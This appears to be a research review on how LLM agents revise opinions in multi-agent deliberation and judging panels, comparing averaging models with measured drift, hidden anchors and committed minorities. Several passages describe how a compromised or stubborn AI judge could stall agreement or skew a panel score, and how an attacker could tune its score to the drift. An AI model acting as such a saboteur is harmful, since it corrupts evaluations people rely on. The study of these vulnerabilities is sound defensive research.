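*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* compares the two treatments. Three agents in a ring discussed medical diagnoses for five rounds, with no attacker, in 30 runs for each of three language models. The comparison is based on how well the Friedkin-Johnsen model predicts changes from one round to the next, so predicting no change earns no credit. With anchors set to the first answers, the model accounted for 30% to 37% of the variation in these changes. With freely estimated anchors, it accounted for 61% to 86%.

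Much of that gain didn't carry over to new runs. On runs held back from the fitting, anchors at the first answers explained 4% to 12% of the changes, about the same as the DeGroot model. Estimated anchors explained 44% for Llama 3.1 70B, but they didn't improve predictions on average for Qwen3-32B and made them much worse for gpt-oss-20b. The experiments differ too much to compare the percentages directly. Still, a model that closely tracks the level of an agent's beliefs can be poor at predicting their next change, and a panel designer needs that prediction to forecast the effect of one more exchange round.

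### Groups that have to agree on a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) uses a task that is closer to scoring. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50. In every round, all agents send each other a number and a justification, then vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds only if all the honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it.

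Even without faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Warning the agents that some peers might be malicious, although none were, lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. The success rate also fell with group size, from 46.6% for four agents to 33.3% for sixteen.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones. Even one malicious agent sharply reduced the success rate. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely stopped on an invalid result.

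This result is compatible with the takeover prediction because the malicious agents were told to prevent agreement, not to take over, and could change their number every round. A stubborn judge gives the others one fixed number to converge on. The game also penalises averaging, because the agents win only by agreeing on one of the starting numbers, and the mean is usually not one of them.

The experiment does show how a compromised judge could do harm without persuading the other judges. If a panel must agree before it reports a score, such a judge can refuse to agree until the rounds run out, which leaves the decision to whatever fallback the designer has chosen. Dhayalkar likewise found that stubborn agents disrupted agreement more than they shifted the average.

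*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports similar failures in a game of this type, even when fewer than a third of the agents were faulty, a level at which classical algorithms can guarantee agreement. Adding a classical filter against extreme values restored agreement in groups where every agent read all the others. This suggests that the task was feasible and that the failures came from how the models revised their numbers.

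In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, software updated the agents' beliefs by formula, and language models only wrote and read the messages. The researchers made between 5% and 40% of the twenty agents completely stubborn. With all four models tested, the average belief of the other agents moved smoothly towards the stubborn agents' position as the stubborn fraction grew.

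The smallest of these minorities is a single agent in twenty. With the settings used, an ordinary agent's settled belief is 55% its own first belief and 45% the average of what it hears. One stubborn agent supplies about 4% of the others' settled beliefs, and eight supply about 26%. The study shows that a Friedkin-Johnsen rule limits a stubborn agent's influence even when the opinions pass through ordinary language. It can't show how a language model would revise its beliefs without that rule.

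### Committed minorities in naming games

Researchers have done more work on how many stubborn members it takes to overturn an established convention. In a naming game, agents meet in random pairs and each picks a name, gaining points if the two names match and losing points if they don't. A committed agent always picks the same name.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 or 48 language-model agents play this game. The agents remembered only their last few meetings. Each group began in full agreement on one of two names, and the researchers then added committed agents that used the other. The share needed to convert the whole group, known as the critical mass, ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model and the name.

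The 2% figure amounts to one agent in a group of 48, but that agent was promoting the name the model already favoured. Each model tended to settle on one of the two names when it started without a convention, and overturning the less favoured name took fewer committed agents. With Llama 3.1 70B, the less favoured name collapsed without any committed agents. A stubborn judge might have a similar advantage if the other judges' model already leaned the same way, for example towards leniency.

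In a naming game, a stubborn minority has little effect below a critical mass and converts everyone when it is slightly above it. The two averaging models have no such threshold. Under the DeGroot rule, any stubborn minority that agrees on a position eventually brings everyone to that position, and under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, the minority's influence grows smoothly with its size.

A simplified version of the game explains the jump. Suppose the group is very large and every ordinary agent uses the name that most of its last five partners used. If 10% of the group is committed to a new name, an ordinary agent initially has less than a 1% chance of having met that name in at least three of its last five meetings. A few agents switch at any time, but they soon switch back, and the new name's share settles at about 11%. If 20% is committed, the initial chance is nearly 6%, and each switch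 makes further switches more likely until everyone has changed. The tipping point in this version is about 16.5%.

Other assumptions give very different thresholds. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) puts the threshold at about 10% in the standard game and about 7% if only the listener in each pair updates. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) simulates whole groups meeting at once. In a population of 327, one committed individual overturned the norm when communication was imperfect, but not when it was perfect.

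*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) extended the game to networks of 10,000 agents, which were simulated from the choice probabilities of four language models to make this scale feasible. In the network with the most uneven connections, the median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they held the least-connected positions. The hub's advantage in the six-agent stars therefore also appears in a different task and at a much larger scale.

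Their results also vary widely between models. In fully connected populations with GPT-4o's choice probabilities, the median critical mass was 10% for the less favoured names and 17% for the favoured ones. With QwQ-32B's probabilities, the medians were 23% and 44%. Passaro and colleagues cite a figure of 25% from experiments with people.

These percentages can't be used as thresholds for a judging panel, where one judge in five is already 20% of the members. In a naming game, agents meet one partner at a time, so an ordinary agent can meet the committed one several times in a row and conclude that the convention has changed. In a panel where every judge reads all the others' scores, each ordinary judge sees the stubborn judge's 2 next to three 8s in the first round, and a judge that followed the majority would stay at 8. Scores also allow compromise, whereas an agent in a naming game must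 choose between two names. A partly persuaded judge can move from 8 to 7, and the others may then lower their scores too.

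## How language models revise, and where that departs from averaging

An experiment with a whole group shows only the combined effect of many revisions. To find out whether a language model averages at all, a researcher has to isolate one revision and control both the model's earlier answer and what it receives from a peer. Dhayalkar did this in October 2026 with eight open models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which are far smaller than the models that lead current rankings.

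### A single revision

In each exchange, the model saw a claim, such as "Bats are blind", and a chat history in which it appeared to have already given its confidence that the claim was true, say 80%. The next message gave a peer's estimate, say 35%, and asked for an updated answer. Dhayalkar combined seven starting values for the model, seven values for the peer, four wordings of the peer's message and 45 claims (15 true, 15 false and 15 unsettled). In a control condition, the message asked the model to reconsider without mentioning a peer. The experiment produced 73,080 exchanges in total.

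Each exchange has a realized weight,

(x′ − x) / (p − x)

where x is the model's earlier answer, p is the peer's answer and x′ is the revised one. For an ordinary judge that moves from 8 to 6.8 after reading a 2, it is (6.8 − 8)/(2 − 8), or 0.2. A realized weight between 0 and 1 means that the model averaged the two numbers, a weight of 1 means that it copied the peer, and a weight above 1 means that it overshot. If the weight is negative, the model moved away from the peer. No table of influence weights can reproduce that, because a DeGroot weight is never negative.

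| Model | Answers outside the range | Outside it against the model's own drift | Moved away from the peer | Drift on true claims (points) | Drift on false claims (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 68.3% | 38.0% | 21.9% | +22.9 | +24.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.9% | 10.2% | 18.6% | +10.0 | +9.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.3% | 8.5% | 8.1% | +0.3 | −7.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.1% | 12.7% | 21.5% | +6.9 | −2.5 |
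| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.2% | +10.2 | −1.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.0% | 4.9% | 24.2% | +10.7 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.4% | 3.7% | 14.3% | +18.7 | −8.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.2% | 8.5% | 4.7% | +5.0 | −8.4 |

Averaging would keep a revised answer between the model's earlier answer and the peer's, but between 22% and 68% of revised answers fell outside that interval. These figures overstate the peer's influence, because the two answers were equal in a seventh of the exchanges, so any change left the interval, and because the models also changed their answers when asked to reconsider without a peer. The rate for answers that left the interval in the direction opposite to these solo changes was between 4% and 38%, and it was below 13% for every model except the smallest.

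When a model's number differed from its peer's by at least 30 points, the model moved away from the peer in 5% to 24% of exchanges. These figures are not corrected for drift, the change a judge would make if simply asked again. Suppose a judge at 8 would have drifted to 8.5, but goes only to 8.2 after seeing a peer's 5. The peer lowered the judge's score, yet the peer's realized weight is −0.07 and the exchange counts as a move away. Drift can also hide a real reaction against a peer, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

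Judges can be right to move outside the range of the panel's original scores. If two forecasters start from even odds and each finds independent evidence that makes an event 70% likely, their evidence together makes it about 84% likely. Similarly, suppose two judges each give an answer 7, one taking three points off for a false statement and the other taking three off for a missing source. After reading each other's reasons, both could reasonably go to 4. The averaging models don't allow this, so they suit panels that exchange only scores better than panels that exchange reasons.

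### Drift and wording

When two copies of the same model exchange answers and both average with the same weight, one rises by as much as the other falls, so their mean stays the same. In Dhayalkar's exchanges the mean moved, and the last two columns of the table show the average shift. For the two smallest Qwen models, it rose about as much on false claims as on true ones, so the rise can't come from an ability to distinguish them. Llama's mean rose by 19 points on true claims and fell by 9 on false ones.

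Small shifts add up when a group talks for several rounds. Dhayalkar also ran groups of twelve real agents for eight rounds. Their final confidence in false claims was 0.14 with Llama, 0.35 with Gemma 2, 0.47 with Mistral, 0.73 with Qwen 7B and 0.79 with Gemma 3. Changing who read whom moved a model's result by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. The gap between the highest and lowest answer also widened in 6% to 26% of rounds, which never happens under averaging.

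The average drift is only a rough guide to where a group will end up. For Qwen 7B and Gemma 3, the average drift on false claims was slightly negative, yet their groups came to believe the false claims they discussed. The averages cover fifteen claims and all starting positions, while the groups discussed only two of the false claims and passed through only some of the positions.

The wording of the peer's message also mattered. The message could give the estimate plainly, add "I'm certain about this one", or say that the peer was just guessing. In large simulated populations built from the measured responses, Qwen 3B ended at an average confidence of 0.30 with the certain wording and 0.61 with the hesitant one, with everything else the same, including the numbers in the agents' first answers. The certain wording lowered the final mean for seven of the eight models, so it didn't simply make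 the peer more persuasive. Length doesn't explain the effect either, because a longer but neutral message changed the result less than the certain one did, again for seven of the eight.

An influence weight therefore depends on the message as well as on the pair of judges. A stubborn judge that writes "I'm certain this is a 2" could have more or less influence than one that just writes "2", and the direction of the effect may differ between models.

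### Pulls toward a default opinion

Drift would be easy to predict if it always led to the same place. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* tested whether it does by adding to the averaging rule a default opinion that all agents share, which depends on the model and the topic. In the rule's fullest version, an agent's next opinion is a weighted average of this default, its own current opinion, its neighbours' opinions and its first opinion. The researchers fitted the rule to groups of thirty agents running Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3, which discussed climate change, vaccines and gun control.

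Adding the default reduced the accumulated error in the predicted group mean by up to 88%. Adding the first opinion, as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, made almost no difference. The first opinion's fitted weight never exceeded 4%, even though the prompts kept restating each agent's starting stance. The default's weight was between 17% and 37%.

These weights can be converted into the peer pull, ψ, by dividing the weight on neighbours by the sum of all the weights except the one on the agent's own current opinion. ψ ranges from 1% for Llama 3.1 on gun control to 49% for Gemma 3 on the same topic, with a median of 16%. With these values, a stubborn judge in a fully connected panel of five would determine between 20% and 35% of the outcome.

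That resembles the protection the Friedkin-Johnsen model offers, but the remaining influence goes to a default score instead of the ordinary judges' first scores. Suppose the four ordinary judges in the five-judge panel give a default score a weight of 25% and the average of all five current scores the other 75%. If the default is 8, they settle at 5.75, as if they had kept the 25% weight on their first score of 8. If the default is 5, they settle at 3.9, even if they all started at 10. In both cases, the stubborn judge's score has half the weight in the panel's final average, and the default, which perhaps no judge on the panel ever gave, has the other half.

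The researchers warn that the default term may also absorb effects of the prompts and of the method that turned written posts into numbers. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) provides better evidence that the term reflects the model itself. In that study, pairs of agents discussed twelve statements for five rounds. The opinions they moved toward mostly matched the same model's answers when it had no assigned stance. This pull was usually the strongest influence on how opinions changed, followed by the other agent's opinion.

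In the two more capable of the six models Brockers and colleagues tested, GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the other agent's opinion tended to matter more than the default. But these models also changed their opinions least, so the larger role of peers partly reflects a weak default rather than a strong response to peers. Some models, most strongly Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to agree with a statement whether it was phrased positively or negatively. A panel of such judges might drift toward higher scores if the rubric used the statement "the essay is clear" and toward lower scores if it used "the essay is unclear."

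The agents moved mostly in the first round or two, and the estimated influence of the other agent faded quickly after that. If peer influence fades exponentially, a stubborn judge would draw the others only part of the way to its position, as in the earlier example of judges whose attention halves every round.

### Hidden anchors

*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (June 2026) lets every agent have its own default, or anchor. In each round, an agent moves part of the way toward its neighbour's answer and part of the way toward its anchor:

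xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + α(xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)) + βᵢ(bᵢ − xᵢ(t))

Here j is the one neighbour whose answer agent i reads, α is the strength of the pull toward that neighbour, and βᵢ is the strength of the pull toward the anchor, bᵢ. The rule is DeGroot averaging when βᵢ is zero, and the Friedkin-Johnsen model when the anchor is the agent's first answer. The researchers fitted the rule to the three-agent medical discussions described earlier.

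The anchors were about equally strong in all three language models, moving an agent roughly a third of the way to the anchor each round, but their positions differed. Llama 3.1 70B's anchors were clearly outside the range of the agents' first answers in 92% of runs, compared with 37% for Qwen3-32B and 48% for gpt-oss-20b. During discussion, some agent's probability for the correct disease also rose more than 0.10 above every first answer in 77% of Llama's runs, compared with about a quarter of the other two models' runs. In one Llama run, the probability rose from 0.60 to 0.93.

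Only Llama's anchors clearly helped to predict new runs. The anchor model gave the best predictions for eight of the ten diseases with Llama, seven with Qwen3-32B (though it brought no gain on average) and two with gpt-oss-20b. The researchers describe the hidden anchor as close to a single-model phenomenon.

They also point out that they infer the anchors from the answers and don't observe them inside the model. A different mechanism could produce the same pattern. If three agents start out agreeing on a diagnosis, each may become more confident on learning that the others reached it too, just as the two forecasters did. Fitting the rule to such a run would place the anchor above every agent's first answer, even if no agent held a hidden opinion. Llama's pull also didn't reflect better judgement. Its groups reached the correct diagnosis in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for the other two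 models.

Two agents that drift toward the same default will look as if they had persuaded each other. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* separates the two effects by pairing every group discussion with a solo run, in which the same agents reread only their own earlier reasoning. In the solo runs, the variance in the agents' opinions fell by 44% over ten rounds. The groups ended with even less variance in 98 of 108 comparisons, so discussion also had an effect.

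That effect moved opinions to one side rather than to the middle. The assigned opinions were spread evenly around neutral, so simple averaging would have ended near neutral. In 53 runs, every agent that still held an opinion ended on the same side. If a judging panel ends at its stubborn member's score of 2, the match alone doesn't show that this member caused the result, because the other judges might have drifted there anyway.

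### Drift when software does the averaging

Exact averaging doesn't prevent drift if judges communicate in words. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* used software to calculate every revision, so no hidden anchor or repulsion could affect the update itself, but the language models still distorted the beliefs they passed on.

Twenty agents discussed whether a fictional town should expand its railway or keep its roads. Their beliefs averaged 0.50 at the start, and none of the agents was stubborn. The averaging models predict a consensus near 0.50. The groups did reach a consensus, but its position depended on the language model:

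| Language model | Consensus |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.01 |

The two GPT models exaggerated moderate opinions in both directions, and in a balanced group most of these errors cancelled out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated mainly on one side, so that a belief of 0.35 reached the listeners as 0.24, and these errors added up from round to round. A group that wasn't balanced at the start might have drifted with the GPT models too, because if four out of five judges favour a high score, exaggeration mostly pushes upward.

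By ordinary standards, the sentences conveyed the speakers' beliefs accurately. The correlation between what speakers believed and what listeners understood was between 0.94 and 0.97. It was 0.94 even for Llama 4 Scout, whose groups ended almost as far from the correct value as possible. A correlation measures whether listeners understand high beliefs as high and low ones as low, so it doesn't detect a small shift that affects all of them.

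### Why averaging can fit well and still miss the end point

These results seem to contradict other experiments in which averaging models fit well, such as those in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a close fit. Five copies of a language model spent twenty rounds discussing what kind of person a fictional "Noah" was, and software scored how positive each message was. When the copies ran on DeepSeek V3, the DeGroot model followed the scores almost perfectly, with a total squared error of 0.009, but the error was 1.10 with Mistral Large.

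Much of the disagreement comes from whether the models have to predict scores or changes in scores. Suppose that scores across many panels have a standard deviation of 2 points, and that a judge typically moves up or down by 0.4 points in a round. A forecast of no change has an error variance of 0.16, compared with a total variance of 4, so it accounts for 96% of the variation in the scores but none of the variation in the changes. *Hidden Anchors* therefore tested the models on changes, and the averaging models did much worse on that test.

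A good fit from one round to the next can also hide a wrong destination. In the same example, a model that is wrong by 0.1 points in the same direction every round, and otherwise exact, would still account for 99.75% of the variation one round ahead. Over thirty rounds its error could grow to 3 points. Dhayalkar found this combination in the groups of twelve. DeGroot averaging predicted single steps reasonably well, but when Qwen 3B agents discussed a false claim, it predicted that their confidence would move up toward the starting average, while the real agents lowered theirs. (The comparison was a little unfair on the single steps, because the averaging rule used a fixed weight of one half and Dhayalkar's own rule came from the models' measured responses.)

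The DeGroot model's flexibility also helps it fit. With five agents, it has twenty free weights, which He and colleagues estimated from nineteen transitions between rounds, or 95 new scores. They report no test on separate discussions. The topic also helped, because a language model has no reason to hold a default opinion about a person who doesn't exist. Default opinions mattered most, by contrast, on climate change and vaccines.

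The models also differ. Llama 3.1 shows the strongest pull toward a default in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution* and *Hidden Anchors*, and it drifts strongly in Dhayalkar's measurements. Much of the evidence against averaging therefore comes from one fairly old model family. In the experiments with an attacker, most models were larger and a persuasive opponent gave the other agents a strong reason to change their opinions, which may have hidden any drift.

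A designer can probably use the averaging models to estimate how strongly judges respond to each other over a round or two, but the models are much less reliable for predicting where a long exchange will end.

### Ten thousand agents and a committed minority

If drift decides where a group ends up, a stubborn minority should have less effect than the averaging models predict. Dhayalkar tested this in simulated populations of 10,000 agents. In every round, each agent met one random neighbour and revised its answer using a rule fitted to a real model's measured responses. Up to 10% of the agents stayed fixed at a confidence of 0.95. After thirty rounds, the largest minority had moved the population's mean by at most 0.15.

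Simple averaging predicts a much larger effect. Suppose the other agents start at 0.5 and move halfway toward whomever they meet. One meeting in ten is with a committed agent at 0.95, so their average gap to 0.95 shrinks by 5% per round. After thirty rounds, 21% of the gap is left and the other agents average about 0.85, a rise of 0.35.

The measured drift can explain most of the difference. At the start, the committed agents' pull in this estimate is 5% of a gap of 0.45, or about 0.02 per round. The four models whose populations rejected false claims drifted down on those claims by 0.04 to 0.09 per exchange, two to four times as much. For the two smallest Qwen models, the small effect is weak evidence, because their populations ended around 0.9 anyway and a minority at 0.95 could barely raise them further.

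The mean barely moved, but agreement broke down. When 10% of the agents were stubborn, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 91% to 17% for Qwen 3B and from 100% to 0% for Llama, but only from 100% to 83% for Gemma 3. Dhayalkar concludes that stubborn agents split a population rather than bring it around to their position.

The definition of consensus may explain part of this. A run counted as consensus if the standard deviation of all answers was below 0.12. If that calculation includes the committed agents, a population can fail the test even when all its other members agree. For example, if 90% of the agents answer 0.5 and the committed 10% answer 0.95, the standard deviation is 0.135. The population would fail whenever the other agents agreed on a value below 0.55. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since the answers of Llama's populations stayed high on the true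 claim, close to those of the committed agents, and the populations still failed.

A judging panel is also more exposed to a stubborn member than these populations are. The committed agents closed 5% of the gap per round in the averaging estimate, while the stubborn judge in the five-judge panel closes 20% because every other judge reads its score every round.

### A stubborn judge in a panel that drifts

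Suppose the four ordinary judges average all five scores as before, and then each drifts by a fixed amount, d. The distance between their score and the stubborn judge's 2 becomes 0.8 times the old distance plus d. This distance stops changing when it equals d/0.2, or five times d.

| Drift per round | Ordinary judges settle at | Panel mean |
|---|---|---|
| +1.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| +0.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
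| +0.1 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| −0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

An upward drift of 1.2 points a round cancels the stubborn judge's pull. A downward drift takes the other judges' scores below the stubborn judge's and below any score given at the start, which neither averaging model allows. In a panel of fifty, the same calculation multiplies the drift by 50, so a drift of 0.12 points a round holds the others at 8. A larger panel's final score therefore depends more on the judges' shared tendencies and less on any one member.

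If the stubborn judge gave 3 instead of 2, every final score in the table would rise by one point (unless it reached the end of the scale). The judge therefore still has a 100% share of the outcome, even though the panel's final score differs from the judge's own. An attacker who knew the drift could compensate by giving a lower score. With a pull toward a default, the attacker would also have to compensate for the judge's lost share.

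Repulsion can split the panel. Suppose two of the ordinary judges average all five scores, while the other two react only to the stubborn judge and move away from it by a tenth of the distance each round. The second pair rises from 8 to 8.6, then 9.3, then 10, the top of the scale. The first pair falls to 6.8 at first but settles at 7.3. The panel mean also ends at 7.3, so the exchange with a harsh judge has raised it by half a point.

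Newer models may show these effects less because they revise their answers less. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had two or three models debate 50 opinion questions, using the GPT-5.6 family, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Participants ended with the same answer option they had started with in 92% to 97% of comparisons. For Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, whose probabilities Qian could read, the probability of the chosen option stayed close to 100% and changed by only a few percentage points, even after a peer objected.

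The participants' stated agreement changed far more. When the prompt asked for a friendly tone, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker, compared with 10% to 19% under a hostile tone. Someone reading a panel's transcript could therefore think a stubborn colleague had persuaded the other judges when their answers had not changed.

If AI judges behaved like this when scoring, a stubborn judge on a panel of five would have little more influence than the one-fifth share it has in a plain mean. However, each prompt in Qian's debates repeated the participants' initial answers, which may have helped them keep those answers. Choosing a different option is also a bigger step than lowering a score from 8 to 7.

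## Evidence from AI judges that exchange scores

In August 2026, Song and colleagues published the most detailed experiment on AI judges that exchange scores. One of its two judges had strict instructions and the other had lenient ones, but both were free to revise their scores. The results therefore show how unequal two judges' influence can become even when neither is stubborn.

### A strict judge paired with a lenient one

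The judges scored 600 Korean essays on content, organisation and expression, and 700 English news summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They scored each criterion from 1 to 5. Human raters had already scored the same texts. The researchers repeated the experiment with six models: GPT-4o mini, three sizes of Gemma 3 and two of Qwen3.5. In the main runs, a single model served as both judges, so they differed only in their instructions. The panel score was the mean of the two judges' scores after four exchange rounds.

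Song and colleagues also had each judge score alone, which shows where equal influence would have put the panel.

| Average score | Essays | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.49 | 4.29 |
| Single judge with no assigned role | 3.35 | 3.94 |
| Lenient judge alone | 3.57 | 4.23 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.73 | 3.67 |
| Strict and lenient judges after four rounds | 2.90 | 3.83 |

Scoring alone, the lenient judge was 0.086 points above the human average on essays and 0.057 below it on summaries, while the strict judge was 0.754 below it on essays and 0.613 below it on summaries. If the panels had averaged the two judges' scores, they would have been 0.334 points below the human average on essays and 0.335 below it on summaries. They were actually 0.589 and 0.454 below it.

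The researchers don't convert this into a share of the outcome, but their averages allow a rough estimate. The strict judge's implied share is the distance from the lenient judge's average to the panel's, divided by the distance from the lenient judge's average to the strict judge's:

Essays: (0.086 + 0.589) / (0.086 + 0.754) = 80%

Summaries: (0.454 − 0.057) / (0.613 − 0.057) = 71%

If the two judges had equal influence, both figures would be 50%. In a two-judge DeGroot panel, a share of 80% means that the lenient judge gives the strict judge's score four times as much weight as the strict judge gives the lenient judge's.

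On essays, the two judges' final scores still differed by 0.18 points on average. Together with the averages above, this suggests that the lenient judge came down by 0.6 to 0.7 points during the exchange, while the strict judge went up by only 0.1 to 0.2.

### Why the strict judge prevailed without being stubborn

The strict judge's prompt allowed it to revise its scores but set a high bar for accepting praise. For essays, the judge was to accept only claims it could verify in the text and acknowledge no other strengths. The prompt also stated that the judge "may" raise a score it had set too low. The lenient judge's prompt was firmer about concessions. It required the judge to lower any high score it had given without evidence, but only permitted it to reject criticism that identified no real flaw.

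Criticism may also be easier to verify than praise. A strict judge can point to two sentences that contradict each other, and the lenient judge can check them, but no single sentence shows that an essay is well organised.

The prompts for summaries were more even. They told the strict judge to raise scores where it had been too harsh and the lenient judge to lower scores where it had been too generous. This difference could explain why the strict judge's implied share was lower on summaries, but the tasks also differ in language, criteria and length, and drift complicates the comparison.

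Some of the movement might have occurred without a strict judge. When Song and colleagues gave both judges the same neutral instructions, the panel's average was 0.10 points below the single judge's on essays and 0.03 above it on summaries. If the same shifts occurred in the strict–lenient panels, the strict judge's share of the outcome would be about 69% on essays and 77% on summaries, still well over half in both. This correction reverses which task has the larger share, so the difference between the tasks probably means little.

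Song and colleagues describe the lenient prompt as having only about a tenth of the strict prompt's effect, but they measure both effects from the human average. Compared with the single judge with no role, the lenient prompt raised essay scores by 0.23 points and the strict one lowered them by 0.61. On summaries, the two prompts had similar effects, at +0.29 and −0.26, although the single judge's prompt for summaries already asked for a "strict and consistent" evaluator, which may make the lenient prompt look stronger. The strict judge's advantage on summaries therefore arose largely during the exchange and can't be explained by a stronger starting position alone.

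### Neutral judges and hidden scores

Song and colleagues compared each arrangement with the human scores to see whether exchanging scores or assigning roles caused the damage. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a typical distance from the human score that gives extra weight to large errors.

| Arrangement | Error on essays | Error on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge alone | 0.582 | 0.498 |
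| Single judge with no assigned role | 0.644 | 0.682 |
| Two neutral judges, exchanging | 0.733 | 0.687 |
| Strict and lenient judges, exchanging | 0.935 | 0.813 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 0.884 |
| Strict and lenient judges, exchanging reasons only | 1.040 | 0.994 |

Two neutral judges were about as accurate as one on summaries and somewhat less accurate on essays, so most of the added error came from the roles. Nearly three-quarters of the average increase in error on essays came from one model, Gemma3-12B, whose error rose from 0.643 to 1.035. Qwen3.5-27B became more accurate on both tasks. Exchange between neutral judges thus had no consistent benefit, although it required several times as many model calls.

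The lenient judge alone had the smallest errors, but this may only be because the human scores were generous. It was slightly worse than the single judge at ranking the texts.

In the last arrangement, software removed every number from the messages, so each judge read the other's reasons but not its scores. The panels ended at 2.77 on essays and 3.67 on summaries, almost exactly the scores the strict judge gave alone. By the same calculation as before, its implied share rises to 96% on essays and 101% on summaries. This suggests that the judges were not simply drifting toward any number they saw, since hiding the numbers would then have weakened the strict judge's influence.

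Averaging cannot produce a share above 100%, though the excess here is too small to mean much on its own. More importantly, the strict judge gained influence when the lenient one had no number to average. A score of 3 from the strict judge may lead a lenient judge to treat the listed flaws as modest, whereas the same list without a score could suggest a 2. Hiding scores also left the judges further apart, with a final gap on essays of 0.39 points instead of 0.18. Song and colleagues conclude that shared scores work mainly as a signal that helps judges coordinate.

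### Panels that agreed at once and one that never did

The averages hide large differences between the models. On essays, the results were as follows.

| Model | Final gap between the judges | Error of a single judge | Error of the strict–lenient panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.002 | 0.938 | 1.281 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.021 | 0.640 | 1.077 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.093 | 0.528 | 0.526 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.170 | 0.643 | 0.922 |
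| GPT-4o mini | 0.213 | 0.518 | 1.207 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.560 | 0.599 | 0.600 |

The two Qwen3.5-9B judges started one point apart. After one exchange round they were 0.09 apart, and they soon agreed almost completely on a score far below the human one. During the exchange, the panel average fell from 2.76 to 2.32 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 3.08 to 2.45 for GPT-4o mini, which moved both further from the human average of 3.49.

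Gemma3-4B's judges stayed about 0.6 points apart throughout, their average barely moved, and the panel was as accurate as a single judge. Song and colleagues attribute this to neither judge dominating the other, so that the panel behaved like an average of two fixed scores. But staying apart can't be the only thing that protects a panel's accuracy. On summaries, the same model's judges ended 0.07 points apart, and the panel's error still hardly differed from the single judge's. Gemma3-27B's judges also converged on essays without losing accuracy. Both models' errors rose only slightly when they scored essays alone under the strict prompt, so the strict judge in these panels may have had less bias to pass on.

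Close agreement is therefore a poor sign that a panel has found the right score, even when the agreement has another cause. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) rewrote the parts of a rubric on which five judges disagreed most. On news summaries, the judges then agreed more with each other, but their agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change.

Using different models for the two roles didn't remove the problem. Gemma3-27B alone had an error of 0.528 on essays. When it was the lenient judge and Qwen3.5-9B was the strict one, the panel's error was 1.143, slightly more than the strict Qwen3.5-9B judge's error alone (1.055). When the two models swapped roles, the panel's error was 0.746. One badly chosen judge can cancel the advantage of a much better one, at least in a panel of two.

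### Debate compared with a meta-judge

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether exchange makes judges more sensitive to things that shouldn't affect a verdict. Judges compared two answers to the same question by scoring both. In the debate version, one judge gave a verdict, and a critic whose instructions encouraged it to disagree replied with objections and its own assessment. The judge could revise its verdict in each of three rounds, and only the last one counted.

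In the other version, two to four models judged separately, and a "meta-judge" read their judgments and either picked the best one or wrote its own.

Ma and colleagues measured how often the verdict stayed the same when they changed the prompts by swapping the order of the answers, lengthening one answer, saying that most people preferred one of them, or asking the models to reason through the task first.

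One round of debate made verdicts less consistent in all 72 comparisons. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, an average of 79% of verdicts across the nine pairings of judge and critic stayed the same before debate when the answers were swapped. That fell to 70% after one round and was 71% after three. Nearly all the loss of consistency came from the first exchange, even though the critic kept objecting. If the judge were averaging with constant weights, a critic that never conceded would keep moving it in later rounds.

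Meta-judges were about as consistent as a single judge, usually within two percentage points. On the study's second dataset, consistency under swapped answers rose from 79% to 85% when GPT-4o mini, as the meta-judge, read all four judgments and wrote its own. Meta-judges that read only two judgments did worse than single judges overall.

The researchers conclude that debate amplifies bias, but their measure can't fully separate bias from instability. A long conversation gives a verdict more chances to change at random. If debate randomly flipped 8% of two-way verdicts in each run, consistency would fall from 79% to about 70% even if no judge became more biased. Repeating each debate with an unchanged prompt would separate bias from instability.

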